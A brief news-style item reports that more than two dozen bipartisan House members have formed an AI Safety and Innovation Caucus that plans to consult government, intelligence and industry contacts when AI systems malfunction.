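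More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to call their contacts in government, the intelligence agencies and the AI industry to find out why and inform Congress's response.
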